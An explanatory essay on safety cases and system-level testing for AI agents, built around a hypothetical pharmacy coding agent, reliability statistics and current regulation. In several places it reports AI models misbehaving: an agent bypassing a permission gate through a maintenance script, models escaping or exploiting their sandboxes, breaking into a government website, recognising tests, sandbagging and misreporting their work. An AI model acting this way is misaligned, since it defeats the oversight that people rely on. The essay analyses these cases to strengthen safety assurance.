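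Whether the limits are short enough depends on the hazard, as with the theft of secret code. At its original speed, the pharmacy's agent could change 720,000 records in an hour. Help Net Security doesn't mention any hazard that OpenAI used to set the 30-minute limit. Unless the limit is based on a hazard, a drill could show that staff met it but not that meeting it prevents harm.

The template by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues calls for red-teaming misuse safeguards, which also tests several parts at once. This covers hazards that begin with a hostile user. The pharmacy hazard begins with an honest employee's request to correct some dates, so a red team that tried to extract forbidden help from the agent could easily miss it.

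Developers who release a product in stages learn how people really use it, as the pharmacy does in its trial, but they see only the failures that happen to occur. If the gate works throughout the trial, the pharmacy doesn't learn whether the monitor would stop the agent without it. This is a reason for the pharmacy, like a carmaker, to cause faults deliberately.

Defenders of current practice are therefore right that companies test more than their models. Critics still object that companies do not use the hazards to decide which tests to run, and the public record supports this objection for the examples above. That record may be incomplete, because companies have security reasons not to publish the details of their controls.

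A final test would not satisfy Feakins and colleagues, because they want the safety argument to cover decisions made during development. The pharmacy example supports them on one point, since testers can run the test with the failed gate only because engineers had already decided that the monitor should act as a backup and how fast it had to be. Without that requirement, the testers would have had no reason to disable the gate and no way to tell whether 10 seconds was a pass.

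### Combining evidence about the parts

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) describes an "assurance gap". Developers test data, models and tools separately and record the results in different forms, so they cannot combine the results into an argument about the whole system. The paper proposes the Composable Assurance Framework to close this gap.

Each test result becomes a record that software can read. It states the property, a description, the measure, the value, the evidence and the conditions of the test. A cryptographic fingerprint ties it to the exact version of the part that the developer tested. Three kinds of rule then turn records about parts into records about larger units:

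- **Propagation** calculates a new value when a part changes.
- **Aggregation** calculates a value for several parts together.
- **Dependency** makes one property valid only if certain others are.

Before each release, software checks the records against the developer's safety policy and blocks the release if a required record is missing or its value is too low.

Zhao illustrates the method with a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents rated 95% accurate. When the developer adds 2,000 documents rated 80% accurate, a propagation rule uses the weighted average to rate the combined collection 92% accurate. After release, a monitor checks a sample of the chatbot's real answers and finds that the factual error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy requires a rate below 3%, so the engineers receive an alert. Because the rate is also above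 4%, the system automatically returns to the previous version.

The records would make traceability much easier. If the pharmacy changed its permission gate, it could look up every result that depends on the gate and repeat only those tests. But a calculated value can take the place of a test that nobody has run. In Zhao's example policy, the chatbot counts as truthful if its documents and search component pass their checks, even though the language model could still misstate a correct document. The complete chatbot's error rate becomes known only after release, when users are already receiving wrong answers.

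The rules for combining values can also be too optimistic. Zhao considers two models that vote on an answer and have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and suggests the lower score as a conservative value for the pair. Suppose each score is the share of manipulated images that the model classifies correctly, and a tie counts as an error. The pair is then right only when both models are right. This could happen for as few as 40% of the images, if the models fail on different ones, and for at most 60%, so the suggested value is the best case rather than a conservative one.

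Zhao presents the chatbot as a proof of concept and does not claim that one example shows the method works everywhere. The framework could also include the missing tests if the pharmacy required ten records before release, one for each row of its table, including the five for the assembled system. Software would then enforce this requirement, but only after someone had added those tests to the policy.

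### Why carmakers' methods do not transfer directly

Unlike a car, a general-purpose model has no known purpose. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), the CSIRO researchers who ran the pilot with government bids, develop this objection in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They add that some capabilities emerge only after training, that there is often no agreed correct answer to test against, and that a supplier may update the model outside the customer's control. They grant that traditional safety cases already cope with probabilistic risks, human operators and gradual changes in operation, so unpredictability alone does not make AI different.

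The lack of a fixed use is a bigger problem for the model's developer than for the pharmacy, which knows its database, its employees and the jobs it gives the agent. Of the two, only the pharmacy can test its nightly maintenance script. Bloomfield and Rushby ask which general claims about a model would be most valuable to the companies that build applications on it. One candidate is a claim about how often the model looks for a workaround after a tool refuses its request. A developer could measure this with many simulated tools before knowing who its customers are.

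The lack of a correct answer matters less when engineers describe the hazard as a state of the system. People may disagree about whether the agent's code is good, but they can check whether the agent changed a record outside the permit. This would not help with the school caretaker who asks a chatbot about cleaning chemicals, because somebody would still have to judge each answer.

Supplier updates are harder to deal with. If the supplier replaces the model after the trial, the test results for the gate still apply, but those for the whole assembly do not. The pharmacy could insist on a fixed version of the model or repeat the tests after each update. If it can do neither, its safety case should not rely on the model behaving well.

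The objection is strongest for capabilities that nobody lists as hazards because nobody expects them. AISI, for example, had not anticipated that its agents would target real people. Carmakers can miss hazards too, but they do not usually discover that a finished brake can do something unrelated to braking. This difference is a reason to restrict what an AI system can access, so that an unexpected ability has fewer ways to cause harm.

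### Simpler guards around the model

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also has restricting the system as its main idea. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers of critical computer systems typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands. Testing alone cannot establish such a low rate, and nobody understands a large neural network well enough to provide the missing evidence.

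Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two approaches to assurance. Under the *trustworthiness perspective*, developers try to assure the model itself through careful training, fine-tuning and examination. Under the *dependability perspective*, engineers trust the model as little as possible and rely on guards to check its behaviour and step in when necessary. If engineers understand the guards well enough, they can make strong claims about the whole system in the safety case while making only weak ones about the model. Most real designs would fall somewhere between these approaches.

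A guard is easiest to assure when it contains no AI. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a permitted area of the sky. Conventional navigation and guidance systems can determine the aircraft's position and take over at the boundary. They keep the aircraft inside the area no matter how unreliable the AI that normally flies it is.

A self-driving car is harder to guard, because the guard has to locate pedestrians, which usually requires machine learning. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never determined her path. A guard that used the same classifications would also have failed to determine it.

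The pharmacy has both kinds of guard. Its permission gate compares table names and counts records, so engineers can examine it completely. If its monitor also had to judge whether a change made sense for the task, it would probably need a language model. The gate cannot make that judgment. If a permit allows the agent to correct the doses in 100 prescriptions, the gate will accept the changes even if all 100 new doses are wrong.

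Sometimes engineers can redesign a system so that a simple guard is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle bus on its own track, where it does not need to recognise other traffic. The pharmacy could likewise give the agent only a copy of the database and have a pharmacist transfer the corrections. This would save less time, but a mistake could reach a patient only if the pharmacist missed it.

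Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several weaknesses of guards, which add complexity, can introduce new hazards and may cover only some of the dangers. American tests found that automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing against sideways collisions at intersections. If a guard reacts too readily, the main system has to avoid triggering it while also dealing with traffic. Adding another guard helps less than multiplying the failure rates suggests. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent, but there is no feasible way to confirm independence.

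Proponents of "guaranteed safe AI" hope to avoid relying on guards alone by proving that a system meets a formal safety specification within a mathematical model of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this speculative and note that it covers only three of their eight steps: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the system. Even a perfect proof would therefore not reveal that the analysts had missed a hazard or written the wrong requirement.

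The dependability perspective makes the assembled system easier to test, but testing is still necessary. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves attribute many of the worst recent failures in complex systems to unexpected interactions between components that were all working correctly. The nightly script at the pharmacy is a small example, because it bypassed a gate that had no fault. With a gate in place, the pharmacy has to show that the agent can reach the database only through the gate, instead of showing that the model will never attempt a forbidden change. Engineers can check for other routes by examining accounts, scripts and network connections.

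They must also expect the agent to look for a way that they have overlooked. OpenAI's models found and used a flaw in the environment that was supposed to contain them, whereas the autopilot of an unmanned aircraft does not search for flaws in the navigation system that confines it. When the pharmacy adopts a more capable model, it should therefore repeat the test in which the model tries to change other records, even if the gate has not changed.

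## How much confidence testing can give

Suppose the pharmacy replays a month of old tasks, 600 in total, and its coding agent changes no record outside a permit. This gives the engineers some evidence of how often the assembled system will fail, but the true failure rate could still be higher than most people would guess.

### What a clean result can show

Assume that the system fails with the same probability *p* in every trial and that no trial affects another. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* would make a clean result very surprising, so the engineers can rule out large values. By convention, they rule out every *p* that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value satisfies

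(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the system fails at most about 3 times in 1,000. After 1,000,000, they can claim at most about 3 failures in a million. The pharmacy's agent completed 600 test tasks without a failure, which is about a month's work. That supports a limit of one failure in 200, so the testing cannot rule out an average of three unapproved changes a month.

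The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the engineers would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. It is not the probability that the true rate is within the limit, which also depends on what they knew before the test.

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two failures raise it to 6.3/*n*. The table shows what various claims would cost the pharmacy if it could replay 200 tasks a day:

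| Claim: fails at most | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Time for the clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 15 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 41 years |

For a system that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of trials. Testing for a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour requires 300 million hours without a failure, which is about 34,000 years for one copy or 34 years for a thousand copies. This is the ASIL D target for random hardware failures in cars.

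### Failures too rare to observe

At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) set out this problem for aircraft computers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait about 114 years for the first failure, and Butler and Finelli noted that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

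They also examined whether one could instead fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Systems that act rarely but run quickly are an exception. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same target in little more than a year. The pharmacy's permission gate is close to this, because a computer can send it thousands of writes per second and check each response against the permit. Testers cannot check a language model's advice this way if a person has to judge every answer.

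Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence arrives. An observer who starts with no knowledge and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours. To give it the same chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer would first have to see it run for a billion hours without failing.

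Debugging has shown diminishing returns. In one command and control system, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054. Programmers first find the faults that often cause errors, and many that rarely do can remain. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

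### Driverless cars

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars must travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars must drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take them 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years.

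Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has almost covered the shorter distance. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. But those miles include at least one fatal crash. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another car, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. RAND's benchmark counts all road deaths, whoever is to blame, so this one counts. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Clubic reports that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

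Injuries are common enough to measure. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* describes a study of about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. The study found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers in the same cities. This makes a lower death rate plausible but doesn't prove it, because a rare fault could cause few minor crashes and several deadly ones.

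### Starting from prior evidence

Some safety engineers now consider RAND's calculation dated. In a mailing-list message, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) replies that RAND's questions and arithmetic still hold and that a Bayesian calculation would give similar results. The results are similar for an observer with little prior knowledge, but strong prior evidence can considerably reduce the test distance required.

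*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a cautious method called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a few defensible beliefs, and the calculation makes the least favourable assumptions about everything else. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure, before any road test, that a car is at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. The calculation then assumes a 10% chance that the car is only just as bad as human drivers. The odds in the car's favour start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence.

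An assessor who starts out 90% sure that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, rather than no better than them, becomes 95% sure after the car drives 69 million miles without a death. The safer car would complete that distance without a death 99% of the time, and a car no better than people would do so 47% of the time. This result is therefore about 2.1 times as likely for the safer car, which raises the assessor's odds from 9 to 1 to about 19 to 1. The 69 million miles are a quarter of RAND's figure, but an assessor who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million miles, considerably more than RAND's figure.

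In the favourable case, 69 million miles of driving raise confidence from 90% to 95%. Most of the final confidence comes from the prior belief, so the safety case has to justify that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple backup systems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A development method's good track record is a weaker basis. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for this: if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n* and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes would give 90%, but each would have to be a system that met the extreme target, and nobody can measure whether a system has met it.

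### Why results for parts do not multiply

A developer who cannot show by testing that a system fails only once in 10,000 times may try to reach that figure by multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards. Suppose a monitor and a human reviewer each miss one harmful action in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same action once in 10,000. But suppose a tenth of each one's failures have a shared cause, such as a misleading log that both read. The shared cause makes both fail once in 1,000. The remaining failures, 0.9% for each, coincide about once in 12,000. In total, both safeguards fail about once in 900, eleven times as often as the multiplication suggested. A third safeguard that reads the same log would barely help, because the shared cause would make it fail too.

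Safeguards can fail together even without a shared component because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are harder than others. If one action in ten is hard to recognise as harmful, and each of two safeguards misses a tenth of these and none of the rest, each fails on one action in 100. Although they work separately, both fail on one action in 1,000, rather than the one in 10,000 expected if their failures were independent.

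In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and each version ran on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, and versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. When failures are rarer, even a long test may not reveal the dependence. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and coincident failures occur once in ten million hours. Testers who watched for a century would probably see no coincident failure. They could then wrongly conclude that the versions were independent and estimate a system failure rate hundreds of times too low.

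If two safeguards each go through 300 trials without a failure, the results support a failure rate of at most one in 100 for each. Multiplying those rates gives one in 10,000 for the pair, but this assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Showing the same rate directly, without that assumption, takes 30,000 failure-free trials of the two together.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The 3/*n* rule applies if testers draw their trials at random from the situations the system will meet in use. An attacker does not choose inputs at random. Suppose a filter lets through one harmful request in 1,000, depending on the wording. Someone who tries 3,000 wordings has a 95% chance of getting at least one through, and can then reuse and share it. The failure rate on typical requests does not predict how easily an attacker will succeed, which is why the misuse template by Clymer, Weinbaum and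 colleagues uses a measure of the effort needed to get past the safeguards.

Even without an attacker, tests may omit situations that occur in use. If 2% of the pharmacy's future tasks are of a kind absent from the replayed month, such as the recall of a medicine, the engineers cannot claim an overall failure rate below 2% from the replay alone, however many tasks it contains. Repeating tasks can also make the number of trials seem larger than it is. A team that runs ten tasks 100 times each has 1,000 results, but if failure depends mainly on the task, it has only about ten independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 26% rather than 0.3%.

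AI models pose a problem for testing that brakes do not, because they may recognise a test. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, including the work of agents, and asked models to tell which was which. Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate a randomly chosen test example as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both models and people found tests of agents easier to recognise than tests of chat. However, the models were answering a direct question, so the study does not show that they notice tests unprompted or behave differently when they do.

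In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were being tested, and when the researchers varied this awareness, the models took covert actions more often the less aware they were. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

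If a model misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is testing it, and it recognises nine tests in ten, then only about 100 of 1,000 clean trials could have revealed the misbehaviour. The upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour in situations it takes to be real is then about 3% instead of 0.3%. If it recognises every test, the trials give no limit. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In incidents that Anthropic reported in 2026, its models attacked real systems that they mostly took for part of an exercise.

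Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, most weakens an inability argument, which treats failed tasks as evidence of safety. More trials do not help, because a model that is holding back can fail all of them. Sandbagging also affects tests of safeguards. If the pharmacy instructs the model to change forbidden records and no change gets through, the gate may have worked or the model may not have tried very hard. The engineers can send forbidden writes to the gate themselves. They can also observe the agent during the trial on real work, where there is no artificial test for it to recognise.

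After each update, the assessor must decide how much the earlier test results still count. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Zhao and colleagues take a middle course, in which the further testing needed depends on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse. In their example, the old version of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain, 19 million if the assessor is 99% sure, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure. The last figure is higher than the 69 million for the original version because the assessor no longer has the strong prior belief about the car itself, only a weaker one about how the two versions compare.

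Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply similar reasoning to a car that moves from winter to summer driving. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work. For a new language model, it is hard to defend even the assumption that it is no more dangerous than its predecessor, because the new abilities that make it useful may also make it better at getting around a safeguard.

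### Setting criteria for acceptance

An acceptance criterion should start from the number of failures that the organisation can tolerate in use. If the pharmacy can accept one unapproved change a year and gives the agent 7,200 tasks a year, it needs about 21,600 trials with no unapproved change, which would take 108 days at 200 trials a day. If the criterion were only "no failures in testing", the pharmacy could stop after ten successful trials.

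The pharmacy also has to fix the number of trials in advance and count every attempt at the test. A system that fails once in 100 trials on average has a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the engineers keep repeating the test without changing the system, they have a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. If they change the system after a failure, they have to start the count again, because the repair may have introduced a new fault.

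The criterion should treat different types of failure separately. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. They find that records giving only the total number of failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Assessors also have to decide what counts as a failure when the monitor intervenes. If it stops a car and no crash follows, the safe outcome does not show that the stop was necessary, so they have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The pharmacy has the same problem whenever its monitor suspends the agent halfway through a task.

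No feasible number of trials can show that the worst harms are unlikely enough. The 2024 framework by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues uses 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe for a deployment. To show by testing alone that this limit is met, a developer would have to complete 3,000 comparable deployments without a catastrophe. Butler and Finelli saw only two alternatives, accepting a reliability target low enough to test or giving up on establishing the rate by experiment, and liked neither. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

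Bloomfield and Rushby think testing alone is not enough for anything beyond everyday risks. For greater risks, a developer must rely on an argument about how the system works, such as the pharmacy's argument that its agent can reach the database only through the gate. Putting a probability on such an argument may add little. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case preferred verbal categories to probabilities for much the same reason.

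An argument of this kind can be wrong too. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a mathematical proof applies to a description of a system, and the installed system may differ. The pharmacy's engineers might prove that the gate's program rejects every forbidden write and then install an old version of it. A few hundred test writes could never establish a failure rate of one in a billion, but they would probably expose that mistake, because a single forbidden write that gets through refutes the claim that none can.

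## Rules for release and for keeping a safety case current

Even if the pharmacy's engineers set a strict acceptance criterion, a manager can drop it a week before release. Laws and company rules exist partly to prevent this. Not all of them require a developer to test the deployed system against the hazards it first identified, and often only the developer checks.

### The EU AI Act

Among general laws on AI, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to the chain in ISO 26262. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 9 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and judge whether the residual risk from each hazard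 is acceptable. Before release, it must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it has already set.

Article 9 applies to a system with an intended purpose, so results for the model alone would rarely be enough. But it does not require a recorded link from each hazard to a test, so a provider could report one accuracy figure for the whole system without showing which hazard it relates to. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, the provider assesses its own compliance. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems, as well as products that already needed outside certification.

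The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cars fall under the EU's separate vehicle-approval laws, so Article 9 does not apply to them directly.

### General-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act, and most of them use a voluntary code of practice to show compliance. Under the code, a developer writes a safety framework and then sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Evaluations should match the model's expected use, with similar scaffolding and tools, which brings them closer to the deployed system. The code also calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions.

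OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets the code and a similar Californian law. OpenAI models the main risks and says this modelling informs its evaluations before deployment. It estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This links hazards to tests, but the categories are very broad. "Loss of control" could include an agent that edits a maintenance script to get around a permission gate, or it could cover only much more dramatic events, and the two readings would require different tests.

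California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. It doesn't require any particular test or an outside audit, but developers must say how far outsiders took part in the assessments. The law mainly makes a company's own promises enforceable, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

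Both states also require developers to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These deadlines help only if the developer notices the incident and recognises it as serious. In June 2026 an OpenAI model in training broke into an Australian government website that held health statistics. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the government only in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day.

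Australia's government has since announced that it will make independent evaluation compulsory for frontier models and create a new regulator to enforce this. The law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that there is no draft law, starting date or definition of which models count. The plan would settle who does the checking. It mentions evaluation of models and security controls during deployment, but the draft law will have to specify whether evaluators test the two together.

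### Automated driving

The UN's rules for automated driving are stricter on both points. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's attention. The manufacturer must show a government authority, or a technical service acting for it, which hazards it has analysed and how the design deals with them. The authority audits these documents and has the vehicle tested on a track and on the road. It also simulates faults in individual units to check that the car reacts as described in the manufacturer's safety concept.

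UN negotiators have since drafted rules for automated driving in general. The rules require a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, track tests, road tests and reporting after release, so the authority sees the argument, the evidence and the car. The authority has two advantages over anyone who wants to check a language model, because governments were already approving cars before automated driving existed, and the authority receives the brakes, sensors and software together in one car.

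### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) gives guidelines for training, a stage that most laws barely cover. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

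The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical measures. Developers should check training tasks for loopholes that would reward a model for cheating. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because a model that loses points for what it writes there may learn to hide its intentions. Developers should keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter. A live monitor should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

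The guidelines also tell developers to track how often a model recognises a test and to set a rate at which the run stops. A clean result is weak evidence if the model recognised the test. To support a limit of one failure in 1,000, a developer needs 3,000 trials that the model does not recognise as tests. The total rises to 6,000 trials if the model recognises half of them and to 30,000 if it recognises nine in ten. A developer could therefore choose the stopping rate according to how many trials it can run.

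For one hazard, an escape from the training environment, the guidelines call for a test of the assembled system. Developers should attack the sandbox (the sealed environment in which the model works), the infrastructure around it and every service the model can reach, using versions of the model they are training. But the guidelines cover only RL training and explicitly exclude deployment, both inside the company and to customers. A model could therefore have an excellent safety case for training and then reach customers with tools and permissions that the case doesn't cover.

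Inside OpenAI, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve the run, and colleagues write down in advance how it might go wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, considers the list far better than current practice but would also let the board and ordinary technical staff veto a run. He also worries that the approach depends on enumerating risks, which was the weak point of the garage door's safety case too.

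### From research to internal use to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) discusses the gap in the guidelines. It divides a model's life into research in sealed environments, practical use by OpenAI's employees, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI says that it evaluates both the model and its safeguards each time, and checks whether the combination is sufficient for what the model can do and access.

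A review of a model's access is much closer to system-level verification than a capability threshold is, because it has to consider tools and permissions, and its result can change even when the model does not. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Once employees use a model, it may reach the internet, Slack and the company's code, so OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system.

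IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI staff can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of giving the instruction. The stop is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own. OpenAI can easily test this, but the harm starts earlier, with the agent's first forbidden action. Under the company's 30-minute limit for alerts, the time from that action to the stop could be 30 minutes and 35 seconds, even if somebody reacts to the alert instantly. A drill that begins with the stop instruction would test only the last 2% of that interval.

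The reviews are internal. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group *may* review the decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. For decisions about severe harm, the company has used its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks a few kinds of dangerous capability. OpenAI is rewriting that framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

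OpenAI acted on a bad result in September, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz, citing the Wall Street Journal, writes that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking for permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. The pharmacy's requirement that the model stop and ask covers the same behaviour. A gate might have contained such a model in the pharmacy, but many customers have no gate, so it was reasonable for OpenAI not to put the model on general sale.

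Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection would matter more if the results had been borderline, because a company that loses money by waiting would then have a reason to interpret them favorably. Outsiders who never see the results could not tell whether it had done so.

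### What outsiders may see

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which OpenAI and other companies accepted independent assessment of their safety controls. The four organisations will get access to some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems.

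Apollo Research, which studies scheming, has the task most like a review of a safety case. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims they will assess:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert oversight.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not provoke subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
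- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim needs evidence from real work, which no benchmark can provide. It also depends on the fourth, because detecting no attempts is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed them.

Transluce will receive safety-case documents and examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests cover enough. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This first phase covers training and internal use, so it does not verify a product as customers receive it.

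Under the publication rules, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that. Transluce, whose first engagement lasts six weeks, may not publicly disclose its findings about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

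In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz points out that the assessors cannot read the company's Slack and can talk only to some of its staff, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also consider these limits a retreat from the promise. Mowshowitz still welcomes the assessments as a first step. The missing check on procedure seriously limits what a reader of a safety case can conclude, because evidence that a safeguard works is of little use if staff may switch it off under pressure.

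### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and common standards

Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access before OpenAI made the same promise. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces the announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Evaluators with such access could follow a hazard from the first analysis to the final test, regardless of what the company published. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The policy relies on published Risk Reports, and Anthropic no longer promises in it to pause whenever safeguards are inadequate. Google DeepMind publishes framework reports on particular models and, in its 2026 framework, promises to assess the residual risk of models that reach certain capability levels.

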